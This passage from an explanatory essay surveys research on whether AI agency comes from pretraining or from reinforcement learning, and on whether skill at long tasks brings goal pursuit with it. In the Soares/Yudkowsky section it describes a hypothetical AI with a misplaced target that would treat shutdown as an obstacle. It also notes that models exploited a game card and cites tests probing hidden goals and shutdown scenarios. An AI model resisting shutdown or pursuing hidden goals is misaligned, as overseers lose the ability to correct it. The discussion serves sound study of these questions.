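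Zhai and colleagues' analysis also fits the thin-layer view better than their headline does. The RL-trained model didn't learn to carry out longer series of searches, since both it and the untrained model stopped improving after two searches. The untrained model already assigned fairly high probability to the tokens in the RL-trained model's successful attempts. Its perplexity was about 2 on the search queries and 3 on the reasoning, roughly equivalent to choosing among two or three equally likely options for each token. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL mostly reweights strategies the model already has toward those that tend to end in a right answer. When they gave one model the search results that the other had gathered, both the searches and the reasoning seemed to contribute a little, but the effects were smaller than the margin of error.

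Zhai and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through extensive post-training, rather than a base model. They also told it in the prompt how to use the search tool. The experiment therefore compares a little extra agent training with none, and can't show how much of the ability to search came from pretraining.

### What changes inside the model

Another way to find out what RL adds is to compare a network before and after training. Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) did this for ten language models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. RL noticeably changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed most of them. When they repeated the RL and updated only the parameters that RL had changed, they got almost the same model.

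Rounding may explain why some of the parameters appear unchanged. Developers usually store a model's parameters in a format with only two or three significant digits, so a very small change can vanish when the model is saved. Even 5% of an eight-billion-parameter model is 400 million parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes, though confined to few parameters, affected nearly every independent direction in which each part of the network can vary. Still, the result suggests that RL leaves most of the pretrained network alone and uses what is already there.

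Constantin Venhoff and colleagues (2025) went further by trying to get the effect of reasoning training without changing any parameters. Their conclusion is the title of their paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted the reasoning steps of models trained to reason at length into types, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each type, they looked for a direction in the base model's internal activity that would make it perform that kind of step. Then, as the base model solved mathematics problems, they pushed its activity in the matching direction whenever the reasoning model's activity indicated that a step was due. In the best case, this closed 91% of the gap between the two models, although they intervened on only about 12% of the tokens.

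This is some of the best evidence that pretraining already supplies the pieces of reasoning. But the base model still needed the reasoning model to signal when to use them, and for an agent that timing may matter more than the pieces themselves. The café agent in Stockholm could count its stock if asked, but a manager has to think of checking the stock before the bread runs out. The tests were also limited to school and competition mathematics, where a dozen kinds of step are enough to solve many problems. Nobody has shown that similar nudges would enable a base model to run a business, or even fix a large piece of software.

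A small change to a network need not be a small change in what it can do. A chess program that chooses the move with the lowest score, when it should choose the highest, may differ from a strong program by a single character. Length matters too. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts:

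0.9^100 ≈ 0.000027

At 99% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

In a test with 64 attempts, the first model would almost certainly fail every one, and the second would look as though it had gained a new ability. Yet the first model already got each step right nine times out of ten. Real agents can often undo mistakes, so these numbers exaggerate the difference, but the point matters for agency in the sense of execution. On long tasks, a model becomes able to do something new by doing old things more reliably. A researcher who measures single steps would therefore be right to say that RL brought out what was there, and one who measures finished projects would be right to say that it created a capability.

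The argument also implies that pass@k is a limited measure of agents, because some of their tasks can't be repeated. Someone with a math problem can let a model try a hundred times and keep the answer that checks out, but a founder can't run a company through the same year repeatedly and keep the best result.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

The experiments so far used small models and cheap training. The laboratories' own figures show what happens at full scale, though with much less control. The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 include several models built on nearly identical foundations. Kaplan set them beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's counterpart to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

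| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss of 0.904 means the base model typically gives the correct next token of OpenAI's code a probability of about 40%. o3 has almost the same loss, yet it scores 22 points higher. Epoch AI calculates that the best models without long reasoning gained about 6 points a year on its own index, whose scores for o1 and o3 are close to Anthropic's. At that rate, a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years. oaoage reports a similar but smaller effect in Anthropic's models, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly equal losses.

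GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a much better base model and no training in long reasoning. Better pretraining clearly helped, but less than what OpenAI did to turn GPT-4o's base model into o3.

RL probably doesn't account for all 22 points. Epoch AI notes that heavier RL, more computation at answer time, and written chains of reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another. The model o3 generates far more text before it answers than GPT-4o does. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a suggestion from METR researchers that models differ in how efficiently they use extra output tokens, and that improving this efficiency can raise benchmark results while the base model's loss barely moves. These explanations overlap, because models learn to use long reasoning well largely through RL. A base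 model that just writes for longer tends to wander or repeat itself.

The timing of progress at different companies also points to RL. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025. He suggests that the two companies may have started large-scale RL for reasoning at different times. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with AI development. With sparse data from only two companies, it is hard to rule out either explanation.

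Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two contributions across more models. He measured the base-model perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its perplexity and release date. At equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. This suggests that roughly half of the progress did not come from better text prediction, though the 95% interval is wide, from 35% to 75%. That half includes everything besides the base model that improved over time, not only RL. Because all 19 were already reasoning models, the estimate also leaves out the jump from ordinary chatbots to reasoning models, which is what separates o3 from GPT-4o.

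All these indexes measure general capability, and agency is only a part of that. One of Epoch AI's results suggests that the gains depend heavily on what developers train for. Progress sped up on three of its four measures when reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, which is based on a programming test called WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not focused on. Zhai and colleagues' mathematics control is consistent with this, since learning to search did not improve performance in mathematics. If RL's benefits stay this close to the training tasks, RL may add a great deal of skill without adding much of the ability Byrnes cares about, working out an unfamiliar job for oneself.

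### What the layer costs

Toolformer improved a model with less than a thousandth of the computation used to pretrain it. RL now uses far more than that. DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, around 5% of the 2.8 million used to train V3. By December 2025 the company was using more than 10% as much computation for post-training as for pretraining on its V3.2 model. xAI announced in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with RL on the scale of pretraining.

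The leading laboratories now rarely publish how they divide their computation, but there is a rough ceiling on how much goes to RL. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. If that total includes RL, and RL were half of it, the RL would take less than 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That limit is about twice what outside researchers think all of GPT-4's training required.

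One reason for the cost is how little a model learns from each attempt. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* takes as its example the tasks that METR uses to test agents. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, o3 succeeded half the time, and a reasonable guess is that it generated about a million tokens per attempt. If the reward only records success or failure, the information in it is at most

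H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

where p is the chance of success. This reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 0.5. So a million tokens of work yield no more than the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Pretraining scores every token, and even a loss of 0.9 amounts to about 1.3 bits per token, more than a million times as much. The reward is worth less still when a task is too hard. With a 1% chance of success it carries about 0.08 bits, and with a chance of one in a million almost nothing.

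The same arithmetic provides one of the better arguments for the thin-layer view. Zhai and colleagues' model made 16,000 attempts during its RL, so the rewards gave it at most 16,000 bits, or two kilobytes, about as much as a page of text. That is enough to identify which of a model's habits work but far too little to teach it a subject. If a few kilobytes make a visible difference to an agent, most of the skill must have been there beforehand. AlphaZero, which had no pretraining, is a partial counterexample. But it played tens of millions of games, and at every turn it learned which moves to prefer from a search through possible continuations, which gave it much more information than the results alone.

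RL also costs money beyond computation, because every task needs an environment for the model to act in and a check that is hard to cheat, and people have to build these or supervise the AIs that do. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. If the environments alone cost that much, agency is a thin layer only in the sense that the base model cost more.

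Once one developer has trained an agent with RL, others can copy the result with much less compute by fine-tuning on records of the agent's work, as LIMI did with 78 records from GPT-5. The compute RL needs also depends on the base model. Suppose the model succeeds at a million-token task once in a thousand attempts. The developer must then generate a billion tokens, on average, for each success the model can learn from. If better pretraining raises the rate to one in ten, ten million tokens are enough. Better pretraining therefore reduces the compute needed to add agency, by a factor of a hundred in this example, even when RL alone turns occasional successes into dependable ones.

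## Does skill at long tasks bring goal pursuit with it?

Both sides of the dispute over thin layers assume that developers add goal pursuit to a competent model, either easily or with great difficulty. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect a fast takeoff, doubt that it has to be added separately. They think a system that can finish long tasks full of obstacles must already be steering toward outcomes, because nothing else would get it to the end. Developers who trained a model to complete year-long projects would then get goal pursuit whether they wanted it or not.

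### Wanting as a pattern of behaviour

In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares (2023) replied to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and who asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds. He answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact".

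He uses "want" in what he calls the behaviorist sense, which concerns only what a system does. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, the word would begin to fit, whatever was going on inside. His argument runs roughly as follows:

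1. A long task in the real world brings surprises that nobody can list in advance.
2. No one can therefore write out the whole plan beforehand, and the system has to revise it along the way.
3. The revisions lead to the intended result only if they keep aiming at the same target. A system that took up a new target at every obstacle could end up anywhere.
4. A system that keeps aiming at one target through all these obstacles wants it in the behaviorist sense.

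If a research project takes 20 experiments with ten possible results each, a complete plan needs 10²⁰ branches, and many of them would have to include new ideas prompted by the results. A good researcher works out only the branch that actually happens, which is why Soares describes reasoners as a way of compressing plans.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is a definition, so the conclusion follows almost automatically, and Soares says it seems nearly tautological to him. The conclusion becomes alarming with a further claim, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants by giving them a taste for good meals and admiring friends. Their descendants kept those tastes but also invented birth control. An AI with a misplaced target would treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle. Soares admits that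 he offers even less argument for the further claim than for the main one.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky had defended a similar view in September 2021, in a long written debate with Richard Ngo that Soares moderated. Ngo again argued that a system's understanding could be far more advanced than its agency. He pictured an AI that is very good at running experiments over a few hours or days but loses track of what it is doing after a week or a month, because nobody trained it to work for longer. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, his write-up of his own position soon afterwards, starts from the observation that systems far less general than people expected had solved several grand challenges in AI, including chess.

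Yudkowsky thought such separations were much harder to achieve than they looked. He said it is difficult to build a system that drives red cars well and is not already very close to driving blue ones. Like Byrnes, he pointed to human brains, which evolved for other purposes and later designed nuclear power plants. He argued that training on sufficiently hard problems tends to find general methods, because one general method can solve many subproblems, and that those methods work just as well for steering the world.

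Ngo then proposed a planner that only writes plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be somewhat safer. But he argued that if someone describes the real situation to it and carries out the plan, the result is the dangerous agent again, with the planner unchanged. A plan that reliably achieves something difficult has to overcome obstacles, and it makes little difference whether a machine or a person carries it out.

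If a good planner is a single command away from being an agent, as this argument implies, then goal pursuit is a very thin layer over planning. Yudkowsky still disagrees with the thin-layer view, but over the earlier question of whether text prediction teaches planning at all. He regarded GPT-3 as a mass of memorised shallow patterns and suspected that adding more network layers would not be enough.

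Yudkowsky also made an exception for mathematics. He thought it might be much easier to build a system that proves theorems at a superhuman level without being agentic, perhaps with an outer program directing the search, as in AlphaZero. Science seemed different to him because it requires forming hypotheses about the real world and choosing experiments to tell them apart. Claude's part in Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore doesn't settle the argument. Ngo's side can cite it as an example of great competence in a system that shows little sign of ambition, but Yudkowsky had already made an exception for mathematics five years earlier.

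Researchers also disagree about how suddenly planning would appear. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the debate for the Alignment Newsletter, expects shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually until they amount to planning. He interprets Yudkowsky as expecting a sharper change. If Shah is right, goal pursuit could come with skill at long tasks, as Soares says, but still develop slowly enough for everyone to see.

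### Pursuing a goal and having one

The most important objection came in the comments on Soares's post. A system that is good at saying which action would do most to bring about X may help just as readily with Y when asked. Such a system can find means to an end but has no end of its own. Surprises along the way don't change this, because a user can ask again after each one. If a system's aims follow its prompt, a user can change them by changing the prompt, but the usual arguments for danger depend on aims that people can't easily control or test. The commenter accused Soares's side of switching between two meanings of "want". In the terms used for the four kinds of agency, Soares shows that execution requires steering, but not that a system has goals of its own.

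Another commenter gave the example of a chess program. It plans many moves ahead but does nothing if its opponent turns over the board, because it steers only the pieces. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem on world models are a more general example. They pursue long sequences of subgoals, but someone else supplies each goal.

Soares's defenders answered that one should look at the whole system. A model may have no goal by itself, but a scaffold that repeatedly prompts it for the next step toward a target will pursue that target, and harder tasks give developers a reason to give the system more of the work of removing obstacles. This is right about scaffolded agents, but the goal in such a system is often a line of text that a person can read and edit. Companies work somewhat like this, carrying out ten-year plans through employees who may be thinking about the end of the week.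 One defender accepted that an AI with visible, controllable wants would be very safe, objecting only that these would still be wants.

So the two sides disagree less about execution than about what training instills in a model. The commenter who objected to Soares's argument also expects more capable models to be more likely to want things, but he attributes this to reward. He thinks a model that earns high reward in many different settings is especially likely to want reward itself, or something that has reliably accompanied it. If he is right, the danger depends more on how developers train a model than on how long its tasks are.

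People don't clearly support either side. They finish long projects, and some of their aims last a lifetime. But one commenter observed that many of her own wants come and go without any effort to preserve them, like a pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't. Someone else replied that the baker's wish for money and status outlives the business. That seems true, but a person can still pursue something competently for years and then drop it without a struggle.

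### Measuring effort apart from ability

If Soares is right, an AI that has the abilities a task needs, and can combine them over many steps, should also apply them steadily toward the result. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to measure whether it does. A poor result can mean that a model lacks ability or that it fails to use what it has, so they compare its performance with an estimate of what full use of its own abilities would achieve:

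goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

Their tasks involve stacking imaginary blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Suppose a model has four blocks and must build the tallest possible tower out of two. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. A model with good but imperfect measuring skills could reach, say, 16.8. If it actually averages 16.2, its goal-directedness is

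(16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) ≈ 0.67

A clumsier model that could manage only 16.0 and does manage 16.0 scores 1, although its towers are shorter.

Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately to estimate what a model would achieve if it used its skills fully. They asked a model to measure the height of one block and recorded its error. They then simulated thousands of tower-building runs, adding an error drawn from those records to each block's height and picking the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. A single measurement is off by about 10% of a block's height, but a model can measure a block any number of times. Averaging 16 measurements cuts the typical error for an 8-centimetre block from 0.8 centimetres to 0.2.

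Besides building the tallest tower, the models had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible, and then to build such towers step by step. In the building task, the program had a 20% chance of replacing an action with a random one and a 20% chance of inserting an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The last task combined all of this with unknown heights. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

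Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, most often because they measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most then chose the wrong blocks. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers but did no better than other models when it also had to decide what to build. The growing length of the input didn't explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still did much worse than it could have.

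The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in largely the same order when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each one rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that they were measuring a real trait that varies somewhat independently of skill. It also counts against a simple version of the thin-layer view, in which a model that has all the necessary skills will combine them once someone states the goal.

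The gap has other possible explanations. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which discourages patient measuring. Knowing when to measure is also arguably a separate skill, as Venhoff and colleagues found for knowing when to use reasoning steps, and testing each skill separately would miss it. The models are also old, since Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025. They left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. Since then, developers have used RL heavily to train models for multi-step tasks, which may have closed much of the gap.

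### Whose goal is it?

To use the measure, researchers must know which goal to score. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. Their main example is a mouse in a maze with some cheese. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and its path may look the same in each case. If there is a second mouse, each animal's best move can depend on what it expects the other to do, and the computation soon becomes unmanageable. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself.

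They criticize Everitt and colleagues' method less than earlier ones because it takes ability into account and so avoids some absurd results. For instance, a stone that can't move no longer scores as high as a mouse on pursuing cheese. But their point about the exact content of a goal applies to the block tasks too. If Gemini's goal was to build the tallest tower, measuring each block only once was too little effort. If its goal was to build a fairly tall tower without wasting the user's time, measuring once may have been sensible, in which case the model was more goal-directed than its score suggests.

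Soares's definition has the same weakness. As another commenter on his post noted, any sequence of behaviour maximises something if one is free to choose what. In both cases, we can address this by specifying the goal in advance, then changing the circumstances to see whether the behaviour still fits. If Gemini was saving time, it should measure more once measuring is quick or mistakes have worse consequences. If we can successfully predict behaviour from a goal in this way, the goal is useful even if attributing it is partly a matter of interpretation.

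*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, similar test of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model saw a map of a maze as text and moved one square at a time toward a goal square. It made more wrong moves in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is what one would expect if the model was heading for the goal rather than following a habit such as drifting to the right.

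When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were steps toward the key. Soares had written that an agent that chases each new shiny thing will not finish long tasks, and this reasoning model was occasionally distracted in that way, even in a maze it could solve. It almost always reached the goal anyway, so the distraction did little harm, but small diversions could do much more harm over thousands of steps.

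Arghal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, and from it recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, along with several upcoming moves. The model's choices mostly fitted this map, so some apparent failures to pursue the goal were mistakes about where things were. Examining internal activity can separate these two kinds of failure better than observing behaviour alone. It doesn't fully answer Rajcic and Søgaard, because locating the goal square in the model's activity doesn't show whether the model is trying to reach the square or to finish the task. The experiment also used a 20-billion-parameter model in a small, fully visible maze, so its results may not apply to a frontier model running a business.

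### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Soares's further claim, about misplaced targets, suggests that a capable AI's failures should have a pattern. If a system pursues the wrong target competently, it should go wrong in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for such a pattern by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

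error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average and has a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 1. A model that answers 10 half the time and 14 the other half has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

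They applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI would behave in situations such as a threatened shutdown. On all of them, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the models attempted the same question repeatedly, the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered.

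The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent ones on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently. Hägele and colleagues take these results to suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

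RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of error that is random doesn't show how large the error is. A system that almost never fails, and whose rare failures are random, would count as highly incoherent despite being extremely good at achieving its aims. A rock, which does the same thing every time, would count as perfectly coherent. He adds that the small networks in the bowl experiment missed the target because they lacked skill, so their bias is little evidence about systems that aim at something else. He also argues that in most of the experiments consistency stayed level or improved as models grew.

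These are strong objections to the broader conclusions, and the researchers accepted part of the criticism. Sohl-Dickstein, the study's senior author, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and clarified that the measure is separate from both the overall error rate and the consistency of successful runs. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues say that the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent, and they present the effect of length as their most robust finding.

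*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* questions the finding about length. It suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, so the scatter comes from the questions and would appear with any model. This may well explain some of the results on multiple-choice questions, but it matters less for understanding how agents fail, because long projects also offer many plausible ways to go wrong. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation but argues that "incoherence" lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

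Even taken at face value, the finding is compatible with Soares's main argument. He says that a system must keep steering to succeed at long tasks, whereas Hägele and colleagues measure what happens when it fails. A model that loses its target halfway through will make different errors each time and fail the task, as Soares would predict. The scattered errors count more against his further claim, because a model secretly pursuing something else should have shown more bias. But a hidden goal would have little effect on answers to a science quiz, so the lack of bias there is only weak evidence against one.

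Models can have an ability and fail to apply it to the task in front of them, so competence and goal pursuit clearly differ in at least one way. RL on long tasks should shrink that gap, because a model that stops measuring too early or goes off after a key earns less reward. These experiments provide little evidence about whether models also acquire goals that outlast a task. Everitt and colleagues score only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt, and Hägele and colleagues can measure bias only when the right answer is known. A more direct test would give one model opposite assignments, such as negotiating for the buyer in some deals and for the seller in others, and check whether its errors lean the same way in both. If they did, that would be much better evidence that the model has a goal of its own than success at any single task, however long.

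## Can a trained language model keep learning on the job?

A deployed language model usually doesn't learn from its work the way a person does over a year-long project, because its developers train it before release and then freeze its parameters, or weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. This protects against malicious users, who could otherwise teach a model to be racist. But it also means that a model's hundredth day in a job starts much like its first, apart from any notes the scaffold has kept.

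Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, argued in 2025 that models therefore don't improve at a job the way an employee does. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, this was the first reason he gave for expecting human-level AI later than many people at the leading laboratories do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out, much as Byrnes does, that a person can quickly learn to operate a robot by remote control, and he argues that robotics therefore needs a human-like learner rather than better hardware. The comparison slightly favors the person, who already has a lifetime of practice at moving their own body.

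Patel's version of the problem is practical, and better notes might solve much of it. Byrnes thinks notes can't solve it, because a network with frozen weights can't build up a new way of understanding something.

### Why a frozen network might be unable to learn

In March 2026 Byrnes argued that a model can't learn by imitation how to learn continually. His example is a deep Q-network, an RL system that learns to play the Atari game Breakout. It starts with random weights and adjusts them as it plays. Suppose a transformer watches a million steps of this and learns to predict the next move, and its developers then freeze it and let it play. Byrnes's argument goes like this:

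1. The Q-network keeps improving because its weights keep changing, with each change building on earlier ones.
2. The frozen transformer can change only its activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads its input.
3. To keep improving as the Q-network would, it has to reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates within those activations.
4. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through them can imitate only a few updates.
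5. It will therefore copy the skill it has seen, but won't go on to discover much better strategies that the Q-network had not yet found.

Byrnes accepts that an ideal predictor with unlimited computation could imitate the Q-network's learning, because it would consider every possible program, including the Q-network's own learning algorithm. He also cites 2022 work by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues on how transformers can imitate a small number of weight updates, so his claim is about scale. One commenter on the post trained a small recurrent network to imitate 50 rounds of an algorithm that chooses among slot machines, and reported that the network kept learning successfully until round 100. But that algorithm only has to store how often it has tried each machine and how well each one paid, so imitating it is much easier than imitating a learner with millions of changing weights.

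To apply this to language models, Byrnes imagines removing linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training data, along with everything that depends on it. He then imagines putting linear algebra textbooks in the context window and asking difficult questions that the books don't directly answer. He predicts that the model will fail. The subject's concepts build on one another, so a reader can't understand an eigenvector (a direction that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning) before understanding how a matrix acts on a vector. A student might need months to learn the subject, but the earlier chapters will have changed her brain by the time she reaches eigenvectors, while the model's weights stay the same from the first chapter to the last.

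### Can notes do the work of new weights?

A commenter replied that the model doesn't have to work everything out in a single pass. It can write an explanation of matrices in terms it can already use, then read that explanation when it gets to eigenvectors. The model's key-value cache also stores intermediate results for every token it has read, and the commenter thinks these can serve much the same purpose as updated weights. RL could teach the model to write explanations it can easily use, and to look for another when the first doesn't help.

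Byrnes answered that information in a transformer moves only upward through the layers. When the model processes a new token, its early layers can read only what the early layers computed for previous tokens. If the model needs all its layers to work out what a matrix is, the result is available only at the top, where no layers remain to build on it. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that writing a token sends the result back to the bottom. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million steps in sequence. Byrnes replied that the notes only make the textbook longer, and the model still has to understand it in one pass each time it writes a token. He doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that has never seen linear algebra.

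Byrnes is right about the layers, but writing tokens does remove the strict limit on sequential steps, as the commenter says. Byrnes grants that a model could in principle simulate any computer this way, though without understanding what the computer was doing. It is unclear how much understanding a model can carry forward in the tokens it writes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can hold at most about 17 bits, while the model's activations contain thousands of numbers. Still, a good definition can save later passes a lot of work, and the model needs to understand only the part that matters for the next word.

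Byrnes gives a good reason to expect notes to be an inefficient way of learning a deep new subject, but he doesn't show that they can't work. To show that, he would need to estimate how many sequential steps it takes to understand an eigenvector, and how far a good explanation can reduce that number. Another participant asked what would happen if the first layer could receive the last layer's output from the previous token. If the number of layers is the obstacle, this fairly modest change to the transformer might remove much of it.

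The first commenter also argued that automating AI research may not require this kind of learning, because machine learning and statistics already have well-developed concepts that may still lead to many improvements. Byrnes similarly thinks that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task by combining things they already knew, without learning anything new. If so, it is very hard to tell from a model's successes whether it can learn, because pretraining covers almost everything people have written down.

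### Models with gaps in their education

A direct test has to withhold some knowledge during pretraining. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered web text down to 88 billion tokens suitable for American elementary school students up to Grade 5, then trained a five-billion-parameter model on it. When they asked about Schrödinger's cat, the model answered that it was a cat with two faces. They also trained an otherwise identical model on unfiltered text.

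They then gave the restricted model three hand-written worked solutions for each type of math problem. These helped slightly with elementary problems and not at all with harder ones. Explanations made no difference at either level. RL produced only a modest gain beyond Grade 5, and including harder practice problems made no difference. The same RL helped the unfiltered model much more.

Byrnes would predict the first result. The second suggests that changing the weights is not enough by itself, since RL did change them. It also fits the evidence that RL works best on things a model can already do occasionally. On Grade 8 problems, the restricted model solved fewer than half as many as the unfiltered one, even with 1,024 attempts per problem.

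However, the model may have failed on harder problems because it is too small to learn well from explanations on any subject. Explanations of elementary mathematics didn't help it either, although it had plenty of relevant knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may be better at learning in context.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether such models could learn the programming language Python from a few examples in the context window. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved a few problems, and every correct program was either one line long or a small modification of an example. One example function encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign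 to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of what an inverse is, but it is much less than learning to program.

The success rate rose slowly as the models grew, which gives the other side some support. Scanning errors also make old text much harder to learn from, and some later material got past the filter, so talkie learned about the United Nations. The models had only a few sample programs and no textbook to explain them. Talkie can't be used for Byrnes's own experiment, because matrices date from the nineteenth century.

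Nobody appears to have run the full experiment, which would give a frontier-sized model a library of textbooks on a subject left out of its training. Preparing the training data could be expensive. Li and colleagues estimated that labelling their entire source collection with a language model would cost about $46 million, so they used cheaper classifiers for most of the work. When tested on texts of known grade level, their filter let no advanced passages through but threw out about 65% of the elementary ones. Linear algebra would probably be even harder to remove, because it appears throughout physics, statistics and computer graphics. The small tests run so far modestly support Byrnes's view of what current models can learn from context, but provide very little evidence about whether the limit will last.

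### Learning a game through notes

Patel's version is easier to test because learning a job seldom requires anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics. Epoch AI tests it with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The part Epoch uses takes an experienced person two to four hours. An agent plays it repeatedly and keeps notes, and only its last games count.

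Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that the models' scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 games, far below the roughly 20 of 21 objectives an expert could reach. The models kept making the same tactical mistake of pressing on toward objectives while letting animals and obstacles drain their cards. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round this way and random play loses 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1. The models also tried few of the possible starting decks. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's strategy guide, they gained only two to three and a half objectives. Their own bad notes were therefore only part of the problem, since they also couldn't make full use of good ones.

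To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch AI compares a model's score after ten games with its score when it gets only two and must do its best immediately. In July the difference was around zero or negative, but by October it had turned positive. Epoch's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that in one setting Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the longer run, and other leading models gained two or three. The best models now average more than the median participant in a trial that 13 people completed. Epoch first had to ban a card that both GPT-6 Astra and the best human player had learned to exploit.

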